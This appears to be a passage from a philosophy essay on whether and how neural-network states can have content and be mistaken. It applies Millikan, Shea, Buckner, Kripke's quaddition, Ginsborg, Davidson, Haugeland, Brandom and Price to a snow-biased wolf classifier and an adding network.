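Ruth Millikan's theory explains what a state represents by looking at whatever uses the state. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann, 2024) describes the theory as a relation between a sender, a signal and a receiver. The receiver has the function of bringing about some effect, but a condition in the world may interfere. The receiver cannot observe this condition directly and can only act on the signal. If it succeeds more often by acting on the signal than by ignoring it, a relation between the signal and the condition must explain the difference, and that condition is what makes the signal true.

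The functions here are selected functions. Pain and Mann hold that natural selection, reinforcement and explicit design can all produce them. When a rat learns to press a lever for food, for example, its earlier presses are the "ancestors" of the present one, and they led to more presses because food followed them.

This theory deals better than MacKay's with the message that a bridge is closed. Drivers have generally done well to act on such messages because the bridges were closed, so on this theory the message is true only if the bridge is closed, even though a detour would also help a driver when the bridge is open but jammed.

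To apply the theory to W, we need something that uses W. Suppose a farmer connects the classifier to a gate that closes the sheep pen whenever W comes on. Closing the gate has protected the sheep because there were wolves outside, and snow by itself does not harm sheep. W therefore means that a wolf is there, and it is false when a husky in snow turns it on. This holds even though W responds to snow, provided that snow went with wolves often enough for the gate to be useful.

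In the original experiment, however, the only users were the researchers, who wanted to know whether graduate students could spot a faulty classifier. They therefore needed it to take a husky in snow for a wolf. If W got its function from their design, producing this apparent mistake was its function. The objection that a deliberately bad wolf detector is still a wolf detector depends on the word "wolf", which already had a meaning when the researchers attached it to the output.

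The function may also be indeterminate when there is a clear user. The standard example is a state in a frog's visual system that makes the frog snap at passing flies. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, notes that in the frog's normal surroundings this state correlates with flies, with frog food, and with small dark moving things. Millikan took the state to represent frog food, since the purpose of snapping is to eat. Karen Neander favoured small dark moving things, which fits what the frog can detect. If somebody flicks an inedible pellet past the frog, the state is false on Millikan's view and true on Neander's. The same problem arises for the gate. If closing it was useful because it kept out animals that kill sheep, W might mean "sheep-killer", and it would then be true of a husky that kills sheep.

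### Tasks that feedback stabilises

Nicholas Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science* tries to make functions more definite. Egan quotes its main conditions, which build on one another:

- A robust outcome function is an output that the system produces in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions.
- A stabilised function is an output that evolution, learning, or its contribution to an organism's survival has systematically kept in place.
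- A task function is a robust outcome that is also stabilised, or that somebody intentionally designed the system to produce.

In Shea's theory, a component of a system represents a condition if its correlation with that condition explains how the system's internal processing performs the task, without relying on any further correlation. Shea calls this unmediated explanatory information. The correlation between the frog's internal state and nutritious flying objects explains successful feeding by itself, whereas the state's correlation with little black things explains it only if we add that those things tended to be nutritious. Shea therefore takes the state to represent a nutritious flying object.

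If the classifier's task is to label wolves, Shea's conditions imply fairly clearly that W represents wolves and that the classifier is wrong about the husky in snow. W's correlation with wolves directly explains why the classifier got its training photographs right, while its correlation with snow explains this only if we add that the wolves stood in snow. However, labelling wolves may not have been a robust outcome for this classifier, since it succeeded only under the one external condition its makers had arranged, which was snow behind every wolf.

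Egan's main objection is that theorists choose an unmediated correlation according to what they find convenient. The frog's cell fires because of flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects, and all three relations are equally objective. The relation to nutritious flying objects seems more direct only because we have already described the task as getting nutrients. Likewise, if we describe the task as producing a 1 for some of these 20 pictures and a 0 for the rest, W's correlation with snow explains the success just as directly as its correlation with wolves.

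Shea replies that his account picks out the relevant causal relations without depending on anybody's interests. In his example, a rat computes a route through a maze and finds food at the end. The feedback from that success stabilised both the computation and the behaviour, and there is a fact about which causal relations were involved on that occasion. This seems a reasonable answer for the rat, because it got food whatever we call its task. The classifier, however, got only a 1 or a 0, and to say that this feedback was about wolves, we have to trace the number back through an annotator who was looking at wolves and knew what they were.

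Egan also doubts that content adds anything to the explanation, because the internal states, their correlations and their history already explain why the frog usually gets fed and sometimes does not. She treats "the state represents food" as a convenient gloss on these facts. Shea thinks this concedes all he needs, because by content he means a relation to distant conditions that explains success and failure. But if Egan is right that we single out one correlation over the others because of our interests, there is no further fact about whether W is wrong about the husky.

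Under Shea's clause about intentional design, if engineers built a classifier to label wolves, then labelling wolves is its task and W means wolf. But the engineers' intention was already about wolves, so they supply W's standard of correctness. The rest of Shea's definition is meant to explain content without presupposing it. Under that part, whether W means wolf depends on whether the training itself stabilised a response to wolves, regardless of what anybody wanted.

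Accounts based on history have another odd consequence. Philosophers discuss a "swampman", a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that lightning assembles by chance in a swamp. It has no evolutionary history, so on the standard versions of these theories it has no thoughts. Egan counts it in favour of Shea's theory that swampman could acquire content fairly soon by learning from feedback. Even so, a network whose weights came from a random number generator but happened to match those of a trained network would at first represent nothing, even though it answered every question the same way.

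### What correction is moving a state towards

Buckner instead ties a representation's content to future learning. If the system were to revise the representation in its current environment, the content is whatever property properly functioning error correction would most likely make it indicate better. When his three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she exclaimed, "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so a theory that bases content on past abilities has trouble explaining why she was wrong. Buckner can say that she meant cat all along, because she was predictably going to learn to leave tigers out.

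He explains how this could work using Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's model of the hippocampus, a network that learns to predict its next sensory input, which other brain areas have already processed. When two input patterns lead to different outcomes, prediction errors push the network's internal codes for them apart. The network also has fewer hidden units than inputs, so it cannot keep a separate code for every pattern and merges those that predict the same outcomes. Over time the codes settle on groups of features that reliably occur together, which for simple animals are mostly natural kinds. Once a code is close enough to one of these groups, further corrections will probably bring it closer, and this tendency gives the code its content before learning is complete.

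Buckner argues that defining content by the end point of correction is not circular, because the corrections don't depend on knowing that end point. An animal that mistakes a decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers, and when neither appears it has evidence of a mistake. The animal doesn't need to be told what its duck code means, because it can detect the absence of quacking with simpler states that already have a more basic kind of content from evolution or earlier learning.

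For the same reason, Buckner sets aside supervised networks, in which a programmer determines the meaning by supplying the right answers. The wolf classifier is supervised, so W has no content of the kind his theory describes, and labeling the husky in snow a wolf is not an error by the classifier's own standard. It also matters that nothing will revise W after training stops. Buckner quotes Fodor's remark that frogs are "prepared to go on going for bee-bees forever", whereas a person who swats at something that only looks like a fly can learn from it. If frogs can't learn the difference, Buckner would deny them this kind of content too.

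A system that kept learning might be different. For example, a camera system in a park might learn by predicting the next few seconds of video, and have a code much like W. When the code activates for a husky in snow, the system predicts that the deer will run, but instead a woman clips a lead to the animal's collar. If surprises like this would shift the code towards responding to wolves, it already means wolf, and its response to the husky is an error even while it still depends mostly on snow. In a valley without dogs, the same code might never receive a correction that separated wolves from snow, so its content could be different even though the two systems were identical at the time.

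The theory can also guide experiments. Ravens guard their hidden food more carefully when another raven is watching, but sceptics say the ravens may be responding to the other bird's line of gaze and have no concept of seeing. In 2016 Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Buckner taught ravens to spy through a peephole while an experimenter hid food. Later each raven hid its own food next to an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of a raven it could not see. The ravens behaved as they did when another bird was visibly watching, though there was no gaze to follow. Buckner concludes that their state was about seeing all along, because they could connect a new cue to it. Some sceptics remain unconvinced.

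The definition's weak point is its reliance on an idealised future. It requires "properly functioning" correction, and if evolutionary history determines what counts as proper functioning, the theory still needs an account of functions. The most likely course of revision may also be hard to identify. Buckner accepts that a child's concept might lie midway between cat and tiger and later split in two, or might drift from one content to another, and treats these as questions for research.

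Buckner also refuses to assign contents that go beyond what the agent could ever learn to distinguish. This allows mistakes during learning but rules out some permanent ones. Suppose all the sensors a learning system will ever have hang above the same lamp. Its predictions may become perfect, and its settled state will then be correct about the warm air above the lamp. On a correspondence view, we might say that it was permanently wrong about the room, but Buckner's theory seems to exclude that description.

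### Models that resemble the world

On the predictive-processing view, the whole brain works by prediction, using a hierarchy of models. Each level predicts the activity of the level below and receives back the part it failed to predict. The brain reduces these errors by changing its models or by acting on the world. Pain and Mann report that Alex Kiefer and Jakob Hohwy, like Paweł Gładziejewski, explain content in such systems by structural resemblance. A map, for example, represents a campus partly because distances on the map correspond to distances between buildings. In a predictive system, the pattern of probabilities among the model's variables resembles the pattern among causes and effects in the world.

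Gładziejewski describes three ways the patterns can match. The model can be right about which sensory patterns each cause tends to produce, how causes affect one another, and how likely each cause is before any evidence comes in. A rat's model of a lever, for example, would include how the lever looks, what pressing it leads to, and how often the rat comes across working levers.

Suppose a model of this kind had learned from photographs like the 20 in the wolf experiment. It treats wolves and huskies as equally common, with 95 percent of wolves and 5 percent of huskies standing in snow. Given only snow, it assigns "wolf" a probability of 0.95. In the park where it now operates, 60 percent of wolves and 40 percent of huskies stand in snow, so the right probability is 0.6. The model misrepresents how snow and animals go together, even on a day when every animal in the snow is a wolf. But a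 perfect model would also rate "wolf" as more likely given snow, so misclassifying a husky need not reveal a fault in the model's structure.

This account of error is more useful than one that allows only a single right or wrong answer, but it must still specify which part of the world the model is supposed to resemble. The same probabilities might hold for polar bears, brown bears and ice. Hohwy has argued that minimising prediction error is equivalent in practice to increasing the mutual information between the model and the world. But mutual information does not determine which part of the world the model represents either. If half of the 20 photographs showed wolves, W carried one bit of information about the animal and one bit about the snow.

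Pain and Mann combine resemblance with Millikan's theory, which they apply to the predictions and errors that pass between levels. They do this mainly because cognitive scientists use several notions of content, and they doubt that one theory will cover them all. Combining theories may be sensible for explaining behaviour, but it is less helpful for the husky, because the same response is false if W means wolf and true if W means snow.

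### Whether an error signal says that something is wrong

If some states have content, an error signal might be about errors in that content. Shea (2012) argues this in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* for the reward signals that neuroscientists find in the brain. Pain and Mann describe the simple learning system that the argument relies on. Its reward prediction error, δ = r − V, is the reward r that the system received minus the reward V that it expected from that action. This is simpler than the reward prediction error in temporal-difference learning.

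The argument is then much like Millikan's. The system uses δ to adjust V, and this improves its later estimates when δ correctly gives the error in V. So δ represents that another representation, V, was inaccurate by that amount. If Shea is right, even quite simple brains contain states about the correctness of other states.

Pain and Mann consider an objection to extending this to predictive processing. A representation of a model's error seems to presuppose that the model already has content, so the error signal cannot give the model that content. They agree and reply that the signal only keeps the model accurate. The model gets its content from structural resemblance, perhaps starting with a rough innate structure.

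Another difficulty arises when a lever pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The right estimate of its average payoff is 0.5, but when V is 0.5, δ is +0.5 or −0.5 on every trial. If V represents the average, δ therefore indicates an error every time, even though V is right. If V instead represents the payoff on the next trial, δ is accurate. The arithmetic is the same on both readings, so something else about the system has to determine which is correct. A critic could also say that δ represents nothing and simply adjusts V, as a thermostat's error signal adjusts the boiler.

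Even on Shea's view, the result does not carry over easily to training a classifier. The estimate V is about reward, and δ is calculated from reward, so V's distance from its target comes close to being a misrepresentation. W is supposed to be about wolves, but its error signal, p − y, is calculated from a label that may be wrong. If that signal represents anything, it presumably represents disagreement with the label.

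### Errors that the system itself can detect

Mark Bickhard, whom Buckner names as a forerunner, requires that a system be able to detect its own errors. A biologist who knows how frogs evolved may be able to say that a frog has misrepresented a pellet. But the frog has no access to its evolutionary history and cannot use it to correct anything, so for Bickhard the error exists only for the biologist. Krystyna Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski also require this ability, and Buckner adds that the system must tend to revise the representation after detecting the error.

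The wolf classifier fails this test because it goes into the same state for a husky in snow as for a wolf in snow, so it cannot detect the difference. Most of the students in the experiment passed. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of the classifier's predictions, two of which were wrong, and asked how they thought it told the animals apart. Twelve mentioned snow. After the students had seen which parts of each image most influenced the prediction, 25 mentioned it, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three.

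Bickhard's demand may be too strong if it means that the system must be able to detect every error. People hold some false beliefs they will never be able to check. A system also can't determine which of its states is wrong just by detecting a mismatch, as with the two thermometers that disagree by 5 degrees. And the state that detects the mismatch could be mistaken, so it needs content too.

Another question is why a mismatch should matter to the system. Bickhard and Wayne Christensen connect functions to systems that must keep producing the conditions for their own survival. In *Predictive Processing and Mental Representation*, Calder (2017) likewise traces norms to certain self-maintaining systems, although he doubts most talk of representation and defends only a very minimal notion of it. A simple example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which tumbles in a new direction when it detects a rising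 concentration of a harmful chemical. But it can survive many false alarms, like the rabbit that bolts at every rustle.

Some animals behave as if they kept track of how likely they were to be wrong. Pain and Mann describe an experiment by Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen in which monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. A correct answer earned a drink and a wrong one earned nothing. The monkeys could instead choose a safe target that always gave about 80 percent as much drink, so answering was the better choice only when their chance of being right was above about 80 percent. As the task got harder, they chose the safe target more often. The monkeys may have represented their own uncertainty about the dots, but they might have made much the same choices if they had only learned that answers about faint or brief motion often go unrewarded.

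## Arguments that being corrected is not the same as following a norm

Philosophers who tie content to learning try to derive a standard of correctness from a record of past successes. In 1982 the American philosopher Saul Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein's later work, published an argument that no such record can supply one. Kripke wrote about people adding numbers, but his argument is easier to follow for a neural network, because engineers can write down everything that happened in its training.

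### A network that adds or quadds

Suppose engineers train a network on every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 56, with the sum as the target. There are 57 × 57, or 3,249, of these pairs, and training brings the loss on all of them to zero. It seems natural to say that the network has learned to add. Kripke invented another function, quaddition, which he wrote as "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
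x quus y = 5, otherwise

Addition and quaddition give the same result for every pair in the training set, so the labels would have been the same if the engineers had been teaching quaddition. The error signal depends only on the output and the label, so given the same starting weights, every gradient step would have been the same too.

Networks that reach zero loss on these pairs can still differ on other pairs. Here are three simple ones:

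| Network | How it gets its answer | 20 and 30 | 68 and 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Multiplies each number by a weight, which training has brought to 1, and adds the results | 50 | 125 |
| Lookup | Finds the pair in a stored table, and outputs 5 if the pair is missing | 50 | 5 |
| Capped | Adds, but cannot output more than 112, the largest sum in training | 50 | 112 |

Only the linear network gives 125, the right answer to 68 + 57. But 5 is the right answer if the function is quaddition, and 112 is the right answer if the function is addition capped at 112.

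More data would not solve the problem, because infinitely many functions fit any finite set of sums but give different answers for other pairs. If the engineers trained on all pairs of numbers below 1,000, they would rule out the existing lookup and capped networks, but not a lookup table with a million entries or a network that caps its output at 1,998.

A bias towards simple functions helps more, because we can use it to work out which of these functions a network will compute. The linear network is an extreme case. No choice of weights would make it compute quaddition, so anyone who knows its design can predict that it will answer 125.

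The linear network's simplicity bias explains why it answers 125, but doesn't determine whether that answer is correct. Suppose the training pairs came from the records of a courier company that adds two charges but bills a flat 5 euros whenever either charge reaches 57. If the records covered only charges below 57, they could be the same 3,249 examples. The same network, with the same weights, would still answer 125, which is correct for addition but would overcharge the courier's customer by 120 euros.

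Kripke's argument also applies to the obvious explanation, that the engineers had addition in mind and the courier had its tariff in mind. An engineer who says she meant addition has only ever worked out finitely many sums. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, explains why it doesn't help to suppose that she gave herself an instruction. The instruction cannot list infinitely many sums, so something must determine how to apply it, and a second instruction for applying the first would need interpreting too. Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what anybody means by "plus".

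The argument therefore concerns whether any system, machine or not, has states with content. It doesn't affect whether a calculator is reliable in the everyday sense, because we take for granted when we judge this that its users read "+" as addition.

### Why dispositions already need the distinction

One might reply that a network computes whatever function it is disposed to compute, including on pairs that nobody has tried. *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (Ginsborg 2011) lists Kripke's three objections to the equivalent claim about people: dispositions are finite, some are dispositions to make mistakes, and at best they determine what someone will say, not what she should say.

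The first objection applies to ordinary computers. In the common 32-bit format for decimal numbers, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot store 16,777,217. If a machine's function is exactly what it is disposed to do, then a network that uses this format does not compute addition.

Suppose a network answers 125 to 68 + 57 but 133 to 68 + 75, which is the result you get if you forget to carry the one. We would call 133 an error, since the sum is 143. But the network is as disposed to give this answer as any other. If its dispositions define its function, it is computing, without error, a function that differs from addition at 68 and 75. To call 133 an error, we have to exclude that disposition from the definition, and we can do this only if we already know which function the network should be computing. So the dispositional account assumes the distinction between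 correct answers and errors that it was supposed to explain.

Millikan notes that people's answers after correction do not reliably show which norm they are following, since they sometimes "correct" a right answer to a wrong one when they add long columns of figures, and they accept wrong corrections from others. The problem is worse for a network in training, which would learn to answer 5 to 68 + 57 if the engineers kept labelling it that way.

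Some philosophers appeal to ideal conditions. They argue that a person might be disposed to give the sum even when she is careless or the numbers are too long for her, just as salt is disposed to dissolve in water even though it won't dissolve in a saturated solution. Ginsborg accepts for the sake of argument that this answers the objections about finitude and mistakes, but nobody thinks that salt does something wrong when it fails to dissolve.

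Kripke imagines a person who picks answers at random for a made-up sign, "*". If determinism is true, there is one definite answer she would give for any two numbers, but no answer would be right or wrong. Similarly, a network with random, untrained weights gives a definite output for 68 and 57, but it makes no sense to ask whether that output is a mistake.

Kripke also finds a reply to the sceptic in Wittgenstein, though he does not endorse it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) also attributes this "sceptical solution" to "Kripke's Wittgenstein". The solution gives up looking for a fact about what a person means and instead describes when a community will say that she means addition, which is roughly when her answers agree with theirs often enough. A network that gave the usual sums might well meet that condition.

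Millikan replies that falsehood is not a failure to agree with a community. In her view, saying something false is more like losing a game of chess than playing by different rules from everyone else, and learning the community's language better does not correct bad judgement. If every annotator called huskies "wolves", a network that did the same would agree with them perfectly, but we could not tell from this agreement whether the annotators had a different word for huskies or were all making the same mistake.

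### The hoverfly and the quoverfly

Millikan answers that purposes supply the standard. A person who adds is trying to follow a rule, and her dispositions are wrong when they don't lead her to follow it. To avoid the regress of instructions, some purposes must exist without being represented. Millikan holds that these are biological purposes, or selected functions, like the heart's purpose of pumping blood, and applies this idea to rules.

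Her example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one place and darts after passing females. He does not fly straight at a female but turns so as to intercept her. According to the biologists Collett and Land, his turn follows a formula:

turn = angle of her image − (angular velocity of her image ÷ 10) ± 180°

If her image is 60 degrees off centre and moving at 100 degrees per second, he turns by 60 − 10 − 180 = −130 degrees, or 130 degrees in the opposite direction. He presumably doesn't represent this formula. Males have a mechanism that produces such turns because earlier males who turned this way caught females and reproduced.

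Millikan then constructs a counterpart to quaddition. Imagine that no male hoverfly has ever met a female whose image moved clockwise across his eye at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Under the "quoverfly rule", he should make the usual turn except in that range, where he should stay put. This rule fits every past success as well as the hoverfly rule does. But according to Millikan, the exception plays no part in explaining those successes, so the hoverfly does not have the purpose of following the quoverfly rule. Similarly, a red, fur-lined coat keeps its wearer warm because it is fur-lined, not because it is fur-lined and red.

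This appeal to purpose differs from an appeal to dispositions. Suppose all male hoverflies had a blind spot in exactly that range. Their dispositions would then match the quoverfly rule perfectly, but their purpose would still be to follow the hoverfly rule, because staying put when a target fell in the blind spot never helped their ancestors reproduce.

Animals can also acquire such purposes through learning. A rat that becomes ill after eating something will then avoid it. If it ate soap, it now has the purpose of avoiding things that taste like soap, even if no rat has eaten soap before and even if an infection caused the illness. Millikan thinks that people come to mean addition by "plus" in a broadly similar way, through general, evolved ways of forming concepts and ordinary arithmetic lessons. She leaves it to psychologists to explain how this works.

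If we extend Millikan's argument to artificial training, all three networks ought to answer 125. Training kept certain weights because they produced sums, and the exception for numbers above 56 explains none of that success. But the same reasoning also gives 125 for the courier's network, which should have answered 5. The function that training selected for that network differs from the one the courier wanted, and we would have to choose between them. Millikan traces purposes to evolutionary history, so she need not accept this extension.

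The argument also assumes that the quoverfly rule is objectively more complicated than the hoverfly rule, and not just more complicated in our vocabulary. She admits that she does not defend this assumption. It is reasonable for flies and coats, but it is harder to be sure about for a large network, where what counts as an extra clause may depend on how we describe the network.

Millikan's reply mainly concerns whether a state has content and can be wrong, but it also yields a surprisingly strong notion of truth. She distinguishes proximal rules, which concern what happens at an animal's senses, from distal rules, which concern things further away. A male hoverfly who chases a pebble follows his proximal rule but fails to follow the distal one, which is to catch females. Likewise, a speaker with good evidence that it is snowing in Atlanta may still say something false, because the distal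 rule is to say that it is snowing there when it is, and evidence is only a means of following that rule. However, the hoverfly does not hold himself to the distal rule, since he does not treat chasing the pebble as a mistake.

### The child who says "42"

Ginsborg looks for something between a bare disposition and a full grasp of a rule. She imagines a child who has learned to count by twos by copying other people, much as children learn to count by ones. The child says 42 after 40, and someone asks whether she should have said 43. She may insist that 42 comes next even if she can't say that she was adding two and doesn't understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?"

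Ginsborg calls this sense that a response is appropriate "primitive normativity", because it doesn't depend on first recognising a rule. She argues that you can take "125" to fit your earlier answers without settling what you meant by them, whereas Kripke assumes you can be confident that you should say "125" only if you can first show that you meant addition. On her account, meaning addition consists, roughly, in being disposed to give the sums while taking them to be appropriate in this way.

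Ginsborg also explains why training alone is not enough. If someone trains a parrot to say "green" using objects that are all green, opaque and inedible, the parrot will also say "green" of a green apple. The training does not determine this, because the apple, unlike the training objects, is edible. The parrot has an innate tendency to generalise from its training by colour, and so does a child. In a neural network, the bias towards simple functions has the same role. Ginsborg accepts that such tendencies explain what both the parrot and the child do, but she holds that the child, unlike the parrot, also takes its own response to be appropriate.

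A network's confidence score does not seem to be the same thing. When a classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.87, the number measures how strongly it favours that label, but the parrot may also favour "green" strongly. The child's resistance to 43 is better evidence. In supervised training, the label 43 would move a network towards 43 however strongly it had favoured 42. A network could be built to resist such labels, but that resistance might just be another trained response.

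*Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* (2019) argues that Ginsborg's solution fails, partly because she has no adequate answer to the finitude problem and because her position risks collapsing into either an ordinary dispositional account or the view that meaning is a basic fact that we cannot explain further. That risk seems real. Ginsborg agrees that the sense of appropriateness does not explain why the child says 42, so it is hard to say how we could detect it in a creature or machine that cannot tell us about it.

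Another question is whose sense of appropriateness counts. In *Wittgenstein on Going On*, Ginsborg discusses Wittgenstein's pupil, who is supposed to be adding two but writes "1004" after 1000. She thinks he goes wrong in a more basic sense than breaking a rule, because he fails to go on as he did before. But 1004 might feel as appropriate to him as 1002 does to us. Ginsborg holds that we are entitled to our judgement, relying on an intuition she thinks we all share. A sceptic might not accept that sharing an intuition makes it correct.

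If she is right, the child has content and, in a simple way, holds herself to a standard. But that standard is only about fitting what came before. A child who recites numbers properly does not yet treat anything she says as made false by how the world is.

### Davidson's second speaker

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, thought that nobody could have beliefs without understanding that beliefs can be false. In one of his examples, a person believes there is a coin in his pocket and then finds the pocket empty. If he is surprised, he is aware that what he believed differs from what he now believes. So surprise in this sense requires a concept of belief, which includes the idea that a belief may be mistaken. Machine-learning researchers also call a large prediction error "surprise", but a network can make such an error without any concept of having been wrong.

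In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), Davidson argues that only creatures that communicate with others can have the concept of objective truth. His argument uses what he calls triangulation. Suppose a learner points at a bird and asks what it is, and a teacher answers, "A cormorant." The learner's response has many causes, including the bird, the light from it and the activity in her eye, and her response alone does not determine which of them it is about. If she and the teacher respond both to the bird and to each other's responses, the bird is the cause their responses share. The teacher also gives the learner a standard by which she can be wrong, since her use of "cormorant" can differ from the teacher's.

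Supervised training contains some of this triangle. An annotator looks at a photograph of a wolf, the network processes the same photograph, and the training signal depends on whether their responses match. But the influence is mostly one-way, because the annotator usually doesn't see the network's answer. The label also enters the update as a number, so the network cannot treat it as another observer's possibly mistaken opinion about the animal. The learner in Davidson's example, by contrast, can eventually correct her teacher by saying, "No, that one's a goose."

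It is less clear that triangulation determines what a response is about. Two observers who had only seen wolves in snow might both respond to the snow, which would then be a common cause of their responses, as well as the wolf. Davidson's adult learner is in a better position because she already knows what a physical object is, but this cannot explain how an infant starts to learn. Davidson admits that his case for tying thought to language is not "anything like a demonstration or proof" and rests partly on what we know about creatures like us.

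Davidson accepts that the argument excludes animals and infants. In a story he takes from Norman Malcolm, a dog chases a cat that runs towards an oak but swerves up a maple, and the dog barks at the oak. People would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson asks whether, if the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. For a person these are different beliefs, because she could hold one without the other. He sees no way to tell them apart in the dog, or to show that it has the general beliefs about trees that anyone who thinks about trees must have.

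Davidson admitted that the view was anthropocentric, but said that the anthropocentrism lay in our concepts of belief and thought, which he was only describing. This is a fair reply if the issue is how we use the word "belief", but less convincing if it is whether an animal's states can be wrong. The dog's behaviour makes good sense if something in the dog represents the cat as being up the oak, even if we can't say exactly how it represents the tree. The monkeys that chose a safe drink when the dots became hard to read also seem to have tracked something about their own judgements, although they had no language.

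Infants raise a further difficulty, because they have to acquire the concept of error somehow. Davidson says we have no good vocabulary for the stages between a mind without thoughts and one with them. Ginsborg's point about rules also applies here. If a child had to grasp a concept before she could practise using it, she could not acquire it through practice.

Davidson connects two of the opening questions by arguing that a creature needs the concept of truth to have beliefs with content. If we accept that dogs and infants have states with content, we must reject that connection, and his argument no longer shows that networks lack content. But we could still agree with him that a creature without a concept of error does not hold itself to a standard of truth, and few people would claim that a dog does.

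Davidson's demand for a network of related beliefs also does not obviously exclude machines. He left open the possibility that only their origin prevents computers from being rational. Unlike Malcolm's dog, a language model can already handle the difference between "the oak" and "the oldest tree in sight" in its sentences. But it lacks an object that it and a speaker can both perceive, like the bird that both people can see, at least if it is trained only on text.

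### Commitment to standards that objects can defeat

The American philosopher John Haugeland emphasized what a person does when something goes wrong. In his 1998 collection *Having Thought*, he argued that to deal with something as an object, a person must be committed to standards for what such objects can and cannot do, and insist that those standards hold.

A chemist might weigh a sealed flask before and after a reaction and find it two grams lighter. According to her theory, mass does not change, so she weighs the flask again, checks the balance and looks for a leak instead of just writing down the new weight. If none of these checks explains the difference, she may eventually have to give up the theory.

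Her standard must exclude some results, or nothing she found could conflict with it. But she must also be able to get the results it excludes. If she adjusted every reading to fit the theory, no measurement of the flask could prove her wrong. On Haugeland's account, her measurements are answerable to the object because both conditions hold and she will not tolerate a conflict between her standard and her results.

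Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the classifier's prediction towards the label whenever the two disagree. Engineers can add a rule for rejecting suspicious labels, such as skipping any example with a loss above 0.9. This rule would have skipped the mislabelled wolf in the earlier arithmetic, which produced a loss of 0.92. But it would also skip a correctly labelled husky that the classifier had confidently taken for a wolf, and it would not make the system re-examine the animal.

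Haugeland doubted that biology could supply such a standard. A bird might avoid yellow butterflies because most of them are poisonous. When it avoids a harmless yellow one, its detector is working as evolution shaped it, so it is hard to see what the bird has got wrong. Millikan could answer that the bird followed its proximal rule about yellow things but missed the rule's distal purpose, which was to sort the poisonous from the harmless. This seems enough to call its response inaccurate. Haugeland would still be right that the bird cannot treat the harmless butterfly as a problem for its way of sorting butterflies.

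His argument therefore bears most directly on whether a system holds itself to a standard of truth, although he also believed that a system could not genuinely think about objects without doing so. The main uncertainty is what commitment involves beyond the chemist's behaviour. Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn", which suggests that something has to be at stake for the system. Thalmann similarly gives lack of vulnerability as one reason why the CLERE network does not have tacit knowledge in the full sense. But if a machine reweighed the flask, looked for leaks and sometimes revised its theory, anyone who denied that it was committed would need to say what else to look for.

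### The parrot and the speaker

Robert Brandom locates the standard of correctness in the social practice of making claims. In *Making It Explicit* (1994) he compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot might be just as reliable, but "red" has no implications for it. A person who calls an apple red is committed to the apple being coloured and can't consistently add that it is green all over. She may have to give reasons if challenged, and others may rely on what she said.

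This comparison shows why reliability does not guarantee meaning. It applies to the wolf classifier, whose output "wolf" has no connection with "mammal" or "not a husky". Language models are a harder case because they can infer "coloured" from "red", treat "green" as incompatible with "red", and give reasons when asked. If meaning were only a matter of such patterns, they would be much closer to the speaker than to the parrot.

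Brandom does not think that patterns of inference are enough to establish a norm. A disposition to infer "coloured" from "red" faces Kripke's problem just as a disposition to add does, since people are also disposed to draw bad inferences. For Brandom, making a claim changes what a speaker is entitled to say and what others may hold her to, and these are social statuses that participants keep track of. The question for a language model is then whether it undertakes commitments or only produces the sentences of someone who does. One test is whether a challenge to one claim changes what the model later says elsewhere, including in other conversations. A model that withdraws a claim in one conversation and repeats it in the next is not keeping track of these statuses.

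A critic may object that social tracking is only another kind of agreement. Brandom replies that each participant distinguishes what a speaker is committed to from what is actually so. For example, I may think you believe the animal is a wolf while I believe it is a husky. This distinction allows for the possibility that a whole community is wrong, although anyone who says so must also speak from some point of view. Brandom's argument is mainly about content, but it makes content depend on a practice in which speakers hold one another to standards.

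### Why disagreement should matter

In "Truth as Convenient Friction," the philosopher Huw Price distinguishes three norms of assertion that Brandom's account of claims tends to treat as one. A speaker breaks the norm of sincerity if she says something she does not believe, and the norm of justification if she says something she believes without adequate grounds. The third norm is truth, by which her claim is incorrect if things are not as she says, even when she is sincere and her evidence is good.

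Price argues for the third norm, truth, by imagining a community that has only the first two, sincerity and justification. Suppose one member says the animal in the park is a wolf, because she found large tracks, and another says it is a husky, because he heard a neighbour calling a dog. Both are sincere and have reasonable evidence. Neither has broken the community's norms, so they have no more to settle than two diners who order different dishes. If they also accept a norm of truth, at least one of them must be mistaken, and their disagreement gives them a reason to go and look at the animal. Price calls truth a kind of friction because it makes people engage with each other's opinions.

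Two classifiers trained on different sets of labels resemble the members of this community. For the same input, one may output "wolf" and the other "husky". Each has a low loss on its own training data, so we might loosely call both justified. Nothing in either training run makes the other classifier's output a reason to change anything. Engineers can average the two probabilities to get a compromise, but this does not treat either output as mistaken.

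Speakers can follow Price's norm without a correspondence theory or any other theory of what truth consists in. They need only treat a disagreement as showing that somebody is wrong, so a deflationist about truth can accept much of what Price says. His argument bears on whether a system holds itself to a standard of truth. It bears more weakly on content, since the community he imagines seems to have beliefs already, though Davidson would probably doubt that it could. Price (2026) has returned to the connection between his account and Davidson's triangulation, which also makes a second person's response essential.

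The American pragmatist Richard Rorty denied that truth is a separate norm of inquiry. He thought we can pursue truth only by justifying our beliefs to other people, including people with new objections, and that we have no further test for whether we have reached it. Price can agree that there is no further test, but he claims that without a norm of truth the two people in the park would have no reason to look for new evidence once each had met the existing standard of justification.

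This disagreement affects what we should require of a machine. If Rorty is right, a system that kept answering new objections would meet the only standard that people meet. Price would also want to know whether the system, when an equally well-supported system disagrees with it, takes the disagreement as a sign that one of them has misidentified the animal.

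## Whether machines trained on text can refer to the world

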